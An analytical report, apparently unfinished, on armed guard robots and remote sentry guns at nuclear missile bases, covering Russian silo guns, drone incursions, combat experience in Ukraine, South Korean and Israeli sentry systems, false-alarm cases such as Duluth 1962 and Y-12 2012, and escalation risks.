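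Sandia also noted that the gun doesn't get tired and that its aim doesn't suffer from a shaking hand. But the person watching the screen still gets tired and bored, and a guard force can fail in ways that better aim would not prevent, even when every sensor works. When protesters cut through the fences at Y-12 in 2012, they set off many alarms and the guards failed to react, according to an official letter reported by Oak Ridge Today.

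States might also use armed robots to protect against disloyal guards, though this reason is less straightforward. American planners take the danger seriously. *Acting Principal Deputy Administrator Corey Hinderstein Remarks at the IDGA Counter-UAS Summit* describes an official threat assessment that covers insiders as well as outside attackers. But none of the American or Russian officials quoted here gives insiders as a reason for remote guns, so this motive is an inference. Remote guns would mean fewer armed people near a missile who could turn their weapons on it, but each remaining operator would control more guns. The American two-person rules limit what one traitor could do, whereas a single operator in charge of 16 modules would have no such check. Dym-2's recorder would only help investigators afterwards.

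### Saboteurs who stay outside the fence

The Russian missile forces have prepared most openly for sabotage. It was the scenario in the Kozelsk trial, and guns with such a short range make sense against people on foot. The war in Ukraine has since made the danger of sabotage much more real and changed the form it takes.

On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service launched small drones from trucks it had brought close to several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. The drones struck long-range bombers parked in the open. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20. The attackers sabotaged part of Russia's strategic forces without having to approach a fence. An armed guard robot could not have stopped the trucks, and could at most have fired at the drones as they arrived.

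Drones have also intruded on American nuclear bases, but so far none has attacked. In 2016, the general then in charge of Global Strike Command complained of drones lingering near weapons storage sites, according to C4ISRNET's *How Minot plans to protect America's ICBMs from drones*. Davis testified that five of the command's eight bases had several incursions in 2025. More followed in 2026, and existing sensors missed some at Barksdale, a bomber base in Louisiana.

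Much about the Barksdale case remains uncertain, even though officials confirmed that drones were there. A spokesman said that the incursions began in the week of 9 March 2026 and that the base was investigating with the police. People on the base had to take shelter for part of a day. 45eNord.ca's *Les États-Unis ont combattu des incursions de drones sur des bases clés* (2026) reports that a confidential briefing obtained by ABC News described waves of 12 to 15 drones that resisted jamming. The briefing suggested that the operators, whom nobody has publicly identified, might have been testing how the guards responded.

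The Dutch Defence Ministry said in November 2025 that troops had fired from the ground at drones over Volkel, an air base where analysts believe the United States keeps nuclear bombs. The drones left, and nobody recovered one. A year later, American security forces responded to unauthorised drones over RAF Lakenheath in eastern England (Stassis, 2026, *US forces respond to unauthorized drone activity at RAF Lakenheath*). The American and British governments do not confirm whether that base holds nuclear weapons.

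### Can a short-range gun stop a drone?

A short-range gun can stop some drones, but it has only seconds to do so. A small drone flying at 100 km/h covers 150 m, the reported range of the Dym-2 module, in between five and six seconds, and the Kozelsk gun's 400 m in about 14. The shorter range hardly gives a person time to find the drone on a screen, decide that it is hostile and aim, unless software does most of this. A drone sent only to take pictures can do so from well outside either range.

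A hardened silo is also a poor target for a small drone, since a charge that could wreck a parked bomber would do little to the missile inside the silo. Mobile launchers in the open are more vulnerable, which fits the emphasis on drones in Russia's 2026 exercise with mobile missiles. Guns fixed in concrete at the silos can't protect those launchers once they move into the forest.

Russia probably built its guns for use against people and later found a second argument for them in drones. It was testing the guns by 2016, years before Ukraine could strike bases deep inside Russia. However, officials talked that year about tracking drones with the patrol robot, and The War Zone wrote at the time that the Kozelsk gun might be most useful against drones.

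American purchases suggest that a state worried mainly about drones may buy sensors and radio-frequency equipment rather than guns. *Joint Task Force commits more than $600 million* (Scher, 2026) reports that the military's counter-drone task force allocated $158 million in April 2026 to protect the country's most important defence sites. In July, AeroVironment announced an $80.5 million order for Global Strike Command's bases (*AV’s Titan™ Selected by JIATF-401 for $80.5 m Award*, 2026). The order covers radio-frequency equipment, cameras and radars, but no guns (Defense Daily, *AV’s New C-UAS Deal Begins With $80 Million Titan Order*). The warhead plants and laboratories have their own programme, which includes a $140 million contract for four sites (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA awards Anduril $140 million contract for counter-drone systems*, 2025). NNSA says its systems track a drone, assess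 whether it belongs to a careless hobbyist or someone hostile, take over its controls if necessary, and destroy it only as a last step.

Guns play a smaller part in countering drones. The task force spent $6.1 million on 210 computerised rifle sights and one drone-detection and jamming system for American bases, but its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, told Unmanned Airspace that the purchase "does not solve that problem". Richmond's *AFGSC, JIATF-401 conduct multi-command C-sUAS qualification at Camp Guernsey* reports that guards from F.E. Warren practised shooting at aerial targets in May 2026, using hand-held rifles with advanced sights. The military has also bought a drone that catches other drones in a net, for use where falling bullets would be a hazard, according to the U.S. Army's *Joint Interagency Task Force announces first Replicator 2 purchase*.

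Some evidence does support using automated guns against drones, though. Jamming doesn't work against drones that resist it, as the ones at Barksdale reportedly did, so guards have to stop them physically. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose an autonomous gun station called Bullfrog to defend its units against drones, according to a company announcement carried by Soldier Systems Daily. So a military with plenty of alternatives still sees a use for automated guns in this role. But the Marines want them for units in the field, which may face many hostile drones. Drones near a silo in peacetime are more likely to belong to a farmer or a curious teenager, and the guards would have to be able to tell these from hostile ones.

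### Prestige and customers

Analysts also infer that prestige is a motive. Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues (2021) argue in *Advanced military technology in Russia* that Moscow announces new weapons to control the story of a technological race that it has declared itself part of. Their main example is the nuclear weapons that President Putin unveiled in 2018, and a machine gun in a concrete well is much less impressive. The argument fits the patrol robot best, since officials promoted it for more than two years and then apparently never fielded it. It fits the fixed guns poorly, because Russia seems to have installed them with little publicity, and a state that wanted them only for show would hardly need to put them at real silos.

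There is better evidence that the hope of sales was a motive, because the Kozelsk gun's designer openly courted oil companies. The War Zone doubted that the gun could protect a pipeline, since continuous cover would require at least one every mile. The hope of sales explains why a company would build such a weapon and talk about it to journalists, but not why the missile forces would want one. Their most likely reason is still that a gun already at the fence can hold up a few armed intruders until the guards arrive.

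## How armed ground robots and sentry guns have performed

No performance figures for guns at missile bases are public, so outsiders have to judge them by similar machines elsewhere. Russia tried a combat robot in Syria, with poor results. Ukraine now uses thousands of ground robots, mostly to carry supplies. South Korea and Israel have built fixed guns to guard their borders. These are more like the Russian silo guns than the mobile robots are, but less is publicly known about them.

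In any of these weapons, the operator link, video feed, target recognition or gun can fail. A vehicle may also fail to get where it is needed.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a Russian robot the size of a small tank, with a 30 mm cannon and machine guns. Its designers intended operators to control it from up to 3 km away. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, described its trial in Syria at a conference in St Petersburg. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) sets out the findings in English.

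Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the robot only from 300 to 500 m away, between a tenth and a sixth of the intended distance. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute each and twice for up to an hour and a half each. The two long failures are more serious because they may have lasted three hours in total, compared with at most 17 minutes for the short ones. Bendett does not give the robot's total running time, so the rate of link failures per hour of use cannot be calculated.

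The Soviet Union's radio-controlled tanks of the 1930s had a control range of 500 to 1,000 m, and less in bad weather, according to an article in the Russian government's newspaper, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026). The Uran-9's control range was no longer among buildings in Syria, although its radio link also had to carry video, which the older tanks lacked.

Other parts of the robot also failed. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* lists six delays and one complete failure of the cannon. The robot could not fire while moving because its weapons and sights were not stabilized, and its running gear needed frequent repairs. The sights could identify targets no more than 2 km away. An optical station meant to detect enemy sights often produced false signals.

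Anisimov concluded that such robots would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. He thought they would do better in one place with repair crews nearby, a role close to that of a fixed guard gun. Nine months after the conference, Military Periscope (2019) reported that the Russian military had accepted the Uran-9 anyway. But nobody has seen it at the front in Ukraine, according to StateWatch (2026), a Kyiv research group that surveyed Russia's ground robots. Official acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a Russian robot works.

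### Ukraine's robots: many deliveries, few gunfights

Anisimov's forecast was too pessimistic about ground robots in general. Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that combat makes up only 2% of the robots' tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the most experienced units.

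That 2% is a share of tasks, and the share of robots that carry guns may be quite different. National figures do not help estimate that share, because *Robots at work* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the missions it counts as logistics and evacuation. The war has therefore produced a great deal of evidence about driving robots under fire, but much less about firing weapons from them.

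Ground robots suffer heavy losses. The head of Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. An officer in another brigade said that robots sent to evacuate the wounded failed to reach them four times out of five. That figure covers only evacuations in a single brigade, according to the longer account that SoylentNews reposted from Ars Technica, although some reports apply it to ground robots generally. Ukraine says its drone units destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). Specialists checked the videos of these strikes, but calculating a loss rate would require knowing the size of the Russian fleet.

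The worst single loss may have been near Lyman in October 2026, when Russian sources say Ukraine lost all 28 armed robots it used in an assault. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) could not confirm the number or the outcome. Drones and mines cause many of the losses in Ukraine, but a robot guarding a base in peacetime would face neither.

The armed robot whose job came closest to guarding a site was the Droid TW 12.7, a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. In 2025 a Ukrainian unit used one to hold a position for 45 days with no soldiers there. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that crews serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours. *Robots dont bleed*, a Fakti.bg article retelling a report in The Telegraph, says the robot had to leave its post for this and that each redeployment took about four hours. If four hours covers the whole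 absence, the position was empty about a twelfth of the time.

*The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that drones also kept constant watch, found the attackers and passed their positions to the robot's operator. The unit's commander said that the robot was never hit and that the Russians could not tell it from soldiers. These accounts all rely on the corps that ran the operation, which was proud of it, but they are fair evidence that a remote gun can hold a small area for weeks if other sensors find its targets and people look after it often.

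### Losing the link and misreading the picture

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, calls communication the hardest problem for ground robots. Hills, buildings and trees block their signals much more than a flying drone's. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, he says that a robot that loses its link either stops or becomes uncontrolled.

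Crews switch between radio, satellite, fibre-optic cable and airborne relays because each has a weakness. StateWatch reports that jammers easily suppress the standard radio channels on Russian robots. A cable cannot be jammed, but it limits how far the robot can go and may break, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out. Hills do not block satellite links, but Bidochko reports that since mid-2026 Russia has been jamming the frequencies that Ukraine's Starlink terminals use. A Russian robot operator claimed in TASS's *Ground-based robotic systems immune to EW when controlled via satellite* (2026) that jamming did not affect his satellite link, provided the sky was clear and it was not raining, but a guard vehicle would have to work in the rain.

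More autonomy would reduce the dependence on the link. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* claims that current Russian robots can return by themselves or continue along a set route when the signal drops, but this is probably true of few of them. StateWatch found that a Russian military college did not patent a robot with an automatic return function until March 2026, and that the robots in its survey were all remotely controlled. Returning and following a set route are driving functions, and neither requires the robot to fire by itself.

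Even a working link may deliver a poor picture. Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb-disposal technician, writes for the Modern War Institute that Starlink terminals in Ukraine often provide too little capacity for good video. He had similar trouble in Afghanistan in 2013, when he spent nearly 40 minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. None of its four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres to try to piece together the view.

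Delay is a problem for shooting as well as driving. Someone running at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres during a half-second delay, so an operator who aims at the figure on the screen will miss unless the software corrects for the delay.

Software can also help to find the target. The Droid TW 12.7 has one detection mode that flags any movement and another that flags enemy soldiers, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*. Its developers trained the system on combat footage, and it can detect soldiers more than 600 m away. BGR does not report how often it marks the wrong person, which is the figure that would matter most at a missile base. In 2018, Anisimov listed telling friend from foe among the unsolved problems.

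### Who fires South Korea's border guns

The best-known sentry gun is the SGR-A1, which Samsung built for the border between the two Koreas. It is a fixed machine gun with cameras, heat and motion detectors, and a loudspeaker. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) says it can spot a person about two miles away by day and one mile at night, and shoot up to 800 m. It can also reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

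Whether Samsung's sentry gun can fire by itself is disputed. Velez-Green cites several reports that it can select and shoot targets while a human supervises. One of the earliest came from the leader of the Samsung team, who said in 2007 that a human "should" make the final decision about shooting. Velez-Green infers that the robot could make that decision itself. This is weak evidence, since an engineer could say the same of a gun that cannot fire by itself. Samsung said in 2007 that a person must turn a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 that the gun could not fire automatically.

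*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), supports Samsung's account. In its description, the gun alerts an operator, who then takes control, warns the intruder and decides whether to fire. Each gun reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander. But Velez-Green is right that a company facing a campaign against "killer robots" would have reason to deny an automatic mode, so Samsung's denials are not conclusive.

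Even the gun's location is uncertain. Velez-Green writes that it was reportedly tested in the demilitarised zone between the Koreas in 2010 and that several were in operation. SIPRI says it never entered the zone, where the 1953 armistice forbids such weapons, and that South Korea has retired it after experimental use in Afghanistan and Iraq. The accounts could be reconciled if the guns stood just outside the zone, but neither source reports this. Neither describes the gun firing at an intruder, so there is almost no public record of how it performs.

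Another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, is a better comparison for a missile base, because Qatar and the United Arab Emirates reportedly use it to protect air bases and other important sites. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to detect, challenge and shoot an intruder without human help. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and give the command to fire. The company told the BBC in 2015 that all its customers had chosen this mode.

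The customers apparently turned down the option of automatic fire, though the claim comes from a company with an interest in reassuring the public. The choice is also reversible. StrategyPage (2020) reports that DODAAM can change most of the safety features to allow automatic firing if a customer asks. It also says that people have entered the prohibited area around exported guns a few times, and that it is unclear whether the gun has ever shot anyone in automatic mode.

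### Israel's guns on 7 October 2023

Israel put a remote-controlled gun called Sentry Tech on its boundary with Gaza. There is less dispute about who fires it. According to SIPRI, the system alerts an operator, who takes control, uses equipment on the mount to speak to the person detected, and decides whether to shoot.

The guns were part of a barrier that cost about $1.1 billion and also had radars, cameras and other sensors. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that Hamas used cheap drones to knock out cameras, communications and remote-controlled guns in the first stage of its attack on 7 October 2023. The Middle East Institute says that the drones hit some of the gun turrets, so others may have survived. But even an undamaged gun is of little use if its operator has lost the camera feed or control link.

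Israel's army and its security service, Shin Bet, later said that their intelligence had failed because they relied on technology at the expense of people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. That explanation concerns the failure to foresee the attack, not how the guns performed. A few saboteurs at a remote silo also could not mount an assault on that scale. But the barrier's guns, cameras and communications failed together after it had seemed to work for years. A base that replaces human guards with remote guns takes the same risk, because it loses people who could still see and shoot if the network failed.

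### What would still fail at a missile base

A fixed gun wired to its control room should avoid most communication problems, since a cable can carry clear video with little delay and is immune to radio jamming. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) noted that the designers of the SGR-A1 could ignore the power, communications and traction problems of mobile robots. Guards can also survey the ground beforehand and learn which parts the camera covers badly.

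A patrol robot would still have most of the problems seen in Ukraine. In internal documents cited by StateWatch, the Russian army complains of tracks that clog and break, small batteries and very poor thermal cameras. These problems may partly explain why Russia appears to have installed fixed guns at its silos and never fielded the patrol robot, although officials have not said so.

Sentry guns would still have difficulty telling people apart, and a base could make this harder. SIPRI says that the guns detect people mainly by heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers avoided the problem by programming the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the demilitarised zone as an enemy, because they assumed no civilians would be there. Treating everyone as an enemy would be dangerous at a silo, where the people near the fence are usually guards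 and maintenance crews. DODAAM was reportedly working on software to recognise uniforms, which might protect the guards but would not protect a farmer who came near the fence.

Crews using armed robots in Ukraine soon find out when a gun jams. A gun guarding a silo may sit in a concrete well for years before it has to rise and fire, possibly in winter, so a fault could go unnoticed until then. Regular inspections like those at Minot can confirm that the motors turn and the camera works, but only live firing tests the whole weapon. The Uran-9's cannon failures are not a useful guide to how often a silo gun would fail, because they involved a different gun on a moving vehicle.

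Ukraine's experience also supports the doubt that one operator can use many guns at once in combat, as Dym-2's reported staffing might require. Bidochko writes that each additional drone in Ukraine generally still needs another operator.

Cables and control computers can fail too, and designers must decide beforehand what the gun does then. SIPRI cites published details suggesting that Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down incoming missiles, switches itself off if it is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle and loses contact with the operator. A guard gun that did the same could not shoot a passer-by during the failure, but it would leave its stretch of fence undefended. If it switched to automatic firing instead, it would keep defending the fence, but nobody could stop it. It is not publicly known what the guns at Russian silos would do. Their response would matter most in a crisis, when a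 lost connection might look like the start of an attack.

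## False alarms and intrusions at nuclear bases

Intruder alarms at nuclear bases are almost always false, and guards have both overreacted to harmless events and discounted real intrusions. In 1962 a guard in Minnesota shot at what was probably a bear and raised the alarm, which a wiring fault at another base turned into the order for nuclear-armed aircraft to take off. Fifty years later, guards in Tennessee discounted real alarms while three peace protesters cut their way to a store of bomb-grade uranium. A guard robot would act on alarms from the same kinds of sensor.

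### The figure on the fence at Duluth

The standard account of the Minnesota case comes from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear accidents and near-accidents by the political scientist Scott Sagan. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth saw a figure climbing the fence. He fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm. According to MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII*, sabotage there could have been the start of a Soviet attempt to knock out air defences before a nuclear attack, so the alarm also rang at other bases in the region.

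At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm. In Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, Sagan says that the base should have received a sabotage alarm, but the klaxon for a Soviet attack sounded instead. Pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors, fighters built to shoot down bombers. According to NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, a commander who had realised the mistake drove onto the runway to stop them from taking off. Perfect Duluth Day's *How Duluth almost started WWIII* (2005), a local blog post, credits the duty officer with keeping calm.

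It is less certain that the figure was a bear. MeatEater says the guard soon recognised the animal, while in Racket's version the figure got away. Beach (2014), a history blogger who checked the story for embellishments, mentions later rumours that it was a person arriving late. Several of the popular versions draw on Sagan, so their agreement about the rest of the story adds little to his evidence. Sagan's book has a strong reputation, however. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, called it the most carefully researched study of nuclear weapons safety ever written, in a review quoted by its publisher, Princeton University Press.

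The bear probably did not come as close to starting a world war as headlines suggest. The klaxon was the signal for pilots to take off, and interceptors based in Wisconsin could not have attacked the Soviet Union. A crash, or a nuclear weapon fired at a friendly aircraft over North America, was more likely, and either would have been serious in such a tense week. Racket reports that each aircraft had only one pilot, whose training and resolve were the last safeguard against using the weapon.

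A human guard made the first mistake. He was standing near the fence and saw the figure himself, but he still shot at it. A modern heat-sensing camera might have shown him that it was a bear, so the case gives some support to putting better machines at the fence.

But his shot did no harm beyond the fence. The danger came from the linked alarm systems, which passed on his guess to other bases before anyone had checked it. In one place, a wiring fault also changed the alarm's meaning. Such a fault can stay hidden until someone sounds the alarm. Designers of a guard gun therefore have to decide what else happens when it fires, as well as who fires it. If each shot automatically set off an alarm at other bases or at headquarters, a mistake about an animal could spread as far as it did in 1962.

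### Three protesters at a uranium store

Guards at Y-12, the uranium plant in Tennessee, were too relaxed when three protesters broke in early on 28 July 2012. The protesters cut through three fences and reached the building that stores the plant's highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. Oak Ridge Today names them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and Michael Walli. The building was in an area where guards may use deadly force, according to Huotari (2012).

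Several alarms went off, and the guards knew it at once. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes their response. One officer checked the area by camera but didn't notice the protesters, who were visible in the image. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers assumed the hammering was maintenance work. A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months. The first officer to drive up did not notice the protesters until they approached the vehicle and surrendered. He then let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks.

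A senior official told the inspectors that false alarms and the habit of sending guards to make up for broken equipment may have made the force complacent. The security contractor had also cut patrols after being told to plan for a smaller budget, which headquarters justified partly by pointing to new technology. More equipment did not quickly solve the problem. One camera failed again within days of its repair. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* reports that a later audit found the plant had spent over $50 million on upgrades without integrating its security systems as required.

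An automatic gun covering that fence would probably have killed all three protesters if its sensors were working. People cutting a fence at night where deadly force is allowed would meet almost any condition for firing that a planner might set. If they had been carrying explosives, the gun would have stopped an attack the guards missed, which is a serious argument for automatic firing.

However, officers told the inspectors that maintenance workers often appeared in that area after dark without warning. The office that approves such work said it had a process for informing the guards, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts. If the officers were right, a roofer or repair crew would eventually have encountered an automatic gun. To prevent this, someone would have had to switch the gun off before every visit, relying on the same notices that the officers said they often did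 not receive.

A purely remote-controlled gun would have made little difference, because an officer who does not notice people on a screen will not aim at them. Software that drew a box around the three figures might have made the officer look again, but it would not need to be connected to a gun. The published inquiry does not mention Y-12's remote-controlled guns, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them covered the building.

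The aftermath may also have affected how guards elsewhere behave. The inspectors criticised the first officer for not drawing a weapon, and POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* reports that the guard who apprehended the protesters was the one who lost his job. Other guards could reasonably conclude that using too little force is riskier for them than using too much, even though restraint meant that nobody died in this case.

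### How often the alarms go off

In the Duluth case, a false intruder alarm reached nuclear-armed pilots as a signal of war. At Y-12, guards ignored real intruders at one of the most heavily protected sites in the United States. These two cases show that both kinds of failure are possible, but not how often they happen. Sagan and the inspectors studied them because something had gone badly wrong, and nobody has published a count of similar alarms that ended quietly. Governments may also have kept other failures secret. Any estimate of the failure rate has to start with ordinary alarms.

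The best public benchmark comes from civil nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) divides a perimeter into zones, usually no more than 100 m long, and its design goal allows each zone one nuisance alarm and one false alarm (an alarm with no apparent cause) a day. A one-kilometre perimeter with ten zones could therefore produce 20 unwanted alarms a day and still meet the goal. According to Horowitz's *Topical Report for DMA* (2026), this guidance was still current in April 2026, although a revision was on the way. Real systems may do worse. Russell and Stern write in *Advancing Intrusion Detection Sensor Performance Using Deliberate Motion Analytics* that all sites using current commercial sensors are believed to have elevated nuisance alarm rates.

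Only scattered figures exist for the missile fields. An airman at a missile alert facility in Wyoming said that a week of either day or night shifts brings at least 10 to 15 alerts (Jean, 2025, *Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker*). Most of the recent ones came from a cat that liked to sleep there. The guards put on armour and helmets and take their weapons every time because the base worries about complacency.

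A lieutenant at the same site had dealt with more than 300 alerts in five years without seeing a human threat. That is a small sample for such a rare event. Even if 1% of alerts were real threats, 300 harmless ones in a row would happen about one time in 20.

Missile silos have a similar history of false alarms. The old Minuteman alarms were deliberately sensitive, and a National Park Service history lists squirrels, rabbits and grasshoppers among the causes. In South Dakota, armed guards once rushed to a silo and found two camels, escaped from a nearby Passion play, rubbing against the fence. A local prankster once threw a raccoon over another silo's fence to see the guards come. According to the Park Service history, Air Force records show no potentially dangerous breach of a Minuteman silo. Snow and ice also set off the sensors, and one Air Force Global Strike Command officer said that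 answering an alarm can keep guards outdoors for anywhere from 30 minutes to ten hours.

Software can remove most of these alarms. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have developed a filter that combines several sensors and looks for the deliberate movement of a person rather than rain or waving grass. *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (Russell, 2023) reports a test on a two-fence perimeter in the second half of 2015. The radar and video software produced over 150,000 nuisance alarms, and the filter let one through. The filter also exceeded the Energy Department's requirements for detecting people who walked, ran or crawled.

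At a power plant on Lake Michigan, the filter removed every alarm caused by weather and waves, but it let through too many caused by wildlife to meet the department's standard. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) reports fewer nuisance alarms in every setting tested except water intakes.

These are the developers' own results, and the 2015 figure probably overstates how well the filter would work at a missile base. Most of the 150,000 alarms may have been brief flickers from rain or plants, which are easy to reject. A base that already has one or two alarms a day has presumably removed much of that clutter, and animals may cause most of the remaining alarms. A filter that rejects all but one in 150,000 raw signals would probably do much worse with animals such as the cat.

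### An illustrative calculation

If real attacks are rare enough, nearly all the alarms that pass even an excellent filter will be false. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any country's missile force. "False" here includes nuisance alarms.

Suppose a state has 150 sites, each with one false alarm a day, or 54,750 a year in total. A filter that rejects 99.9% of them still passes about 55 a year. Suppose also that a real attack comes once in 50 years and produces one alarm, which the filter always passes. Over those 50 years, the filter passes about 2,700 false alarms and one real one.

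The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | False alarms passed per year | Share of passed alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 1 in 2,700 |
| One false alarm per site per week | 8 | 1 in 390 |
| 20 false alarms per site per day | 1,095 | 1 in 55,000 |
| Filter rejects 99% | 548 | 1 in 27,000 |
| Filter passes 1 in 150,000, as in Sandia's 2015 test | 0.4 | 1 in 19 |
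| A real attack every 5 years | 55 | 1 in 275 |

The answer varies by a factor of almost 3,000, so the figure of 1 in 2,700 is too uncertain to quote as an estimate. The least certain input is how often attacks occur, since a record with no known dangerous breaches is consistent with one attack in 50 years or one in 500. But false alarms outnumber real ones in every row. Under the original assumptions, a passed alarm would have an even chance of being real only if the filter passed just one false alarm in 2.7 million. If the filter missed one attack in ten, the share of passed alarms that were real would fall only slightly, from 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 3,000, though the missed attack would be serious for the base.

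An attack is more likely in a crisis, which makes each alarm more believable. If leaders put the chance of a raid in a particular week at 1%, only about one passed alarm in 106 would be real, because the filter would pass about one false alarm that week across all 150 sites. This assumes the false alarm rate stays the same, but the rate might well rise if the base sent out more patrols or made its sensors more sensitive.

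The calculation also spreads false alarms evenly over the year, but they actually come in bunches. Russell recorded about 5,000 raw radar and video alarms in one day during a rainstorm. The filter rejected all of them, but if a storm's alarms got past a weaker filter at several silos at once, they could look like a coordinated raid.

Fewer false alarms may not make a mistaken shot less likely at each alarm. With 55 false alarms a year across 150 sites, each site would average about one every three years. Guards who hear an alarm that rarely may take it much more seriously than guards who hear one every night, even though it is still almost certainly an animal. Too many alarms seem to have dulled the guards' response at Y-12, but a very good filter could lead guards to overreact.

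A passed alarm does not necessarily lead to a shot. If a person checks the camera first, they should identify a deer in nearly all of the 55 cases. If the gun fired automatically, each alarm could lead to a shot unless the target was out of range or any further software check prevented it. Most shots would hit nothing or kill an animal, but some of the targets would be people at the fence for harmless reasons.

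Having a person check every alarm would take little time. *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization* (Bandlow, Jones and colleagues, 2016) uses 45 seconds as a placeholder for the time an operator needs to assess one alarm. At that speed, checking 55 alarms a year would take about 41 minutes. Even the unfiltered 150 a day would take less than two hours daily, shared among all the operators in the force. An airman quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine said that guards virtually have to go out and inspect every alarm at the missile sites, even for a rabbit or a tumbleweed. Most of the present burden is therefore travel.

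Human approval is harder when many alarms arrive at once. Bandlow and colleagues model alarm handling as a queue, in which each new alarm waits until an operator is free. With their invented but plausible inputs, one operator at a site with 272 sensors could not keep up with the highest alarm rate, but three could. If a gun fires unless somebody stops it, a waiting alarm may lead to a shot before anyone has looked at the image.

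## How a guard robot could raise or lower the risk of escalation

A shot from a guard robot at a silo fence could lead to a nuclear launch only if several people then made mistakes. How many depends on how the trouble starts. The shortest route to a launch begins with a false report that attackers have reached the silos, and the robot need not fire at all. Guard robots could also make a crisis safer, mainly because an operator several miles away can hold fire without risking their own life, but a base loses much of that benefit if it lets the guns fire by themselves.

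Writers on escalation have paid very little attention to guard robots. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green's *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) briefly says that automation could strengthen the physical defences of nuclear forces, making deterrence more stable, but most of the paper is about warning systems, uncrewed bombers and machines that hunt submarines. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) covers software that advises commanders and weapons that could find and destroy another state's missiles. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) is about conventional wars that threaten nuclear forces as a side effect. Velez-Green's essay on the South Korean sentry gun discusses an armed guard robot, but one on a border. Applying these ideas to missile bases is therefore mostly inference.

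### A killing at the fence

If an armed robot guarding a missile silo killed someone who posed no threat, the death would become an international crisis only if another government cared about the victim, rejected the explanation and responded with force. Someone would then consider using nuclear weapons only if the country that owns the robot retaliated instead of settling and the fighting grew.

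A killing by a guard robot would rarely lead to escalation between countries. Foreigners seldom have a reason to be near a silo deep inside Russia, apart from arms inspectors when a treaty provides for them. A government whose soldier died at another country's missile base would have a reason to keep quiet, because it would otherwise have to explain what he was doing there. Escalation is more plausible between neighbours such as India and Pakistan. SIPRI's 2025 paper notes that short missile flight times between them leave leaders less time to decide. Killing protesters like those at Y-12 would cause a scandal at home, and a diplomatic dispute if any of them held foreign passports.

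In a crisis, the most dangerous of these cases may be the one in which the robot kills the base's own soldiers, even though no other country is involved. If its gun fires on a patrol at night, the survivors know only that somebody is shooting at them beside a nuclear missile. They may shoot back, and they will certainly report the shooting. Commanders then receive accurate reports that gunfire has killed soldiers at a silo, but they may not learn for some time that the gun was their own.

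If a guard robot opens fire, its owner can also blame a malfunction, which lets both governments back down without anyone admitting to an order. But a ministry that has always said its guns are remote-controlled would have to explain who fired. Dym-2's recorder might show whether a person did, if Russia were willing to hand over data from a nuclear base.

Horowitz and colleagues write that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation, which is reassuring. Their definition of accidental escalation includes human error and poor control over troops as well as malfunctions, so it would cover mistakes by armed guards. But this history includes no known case of a robot killing someone at a missile base, let alone during a nuclear crisis.

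### Guns that stop answering

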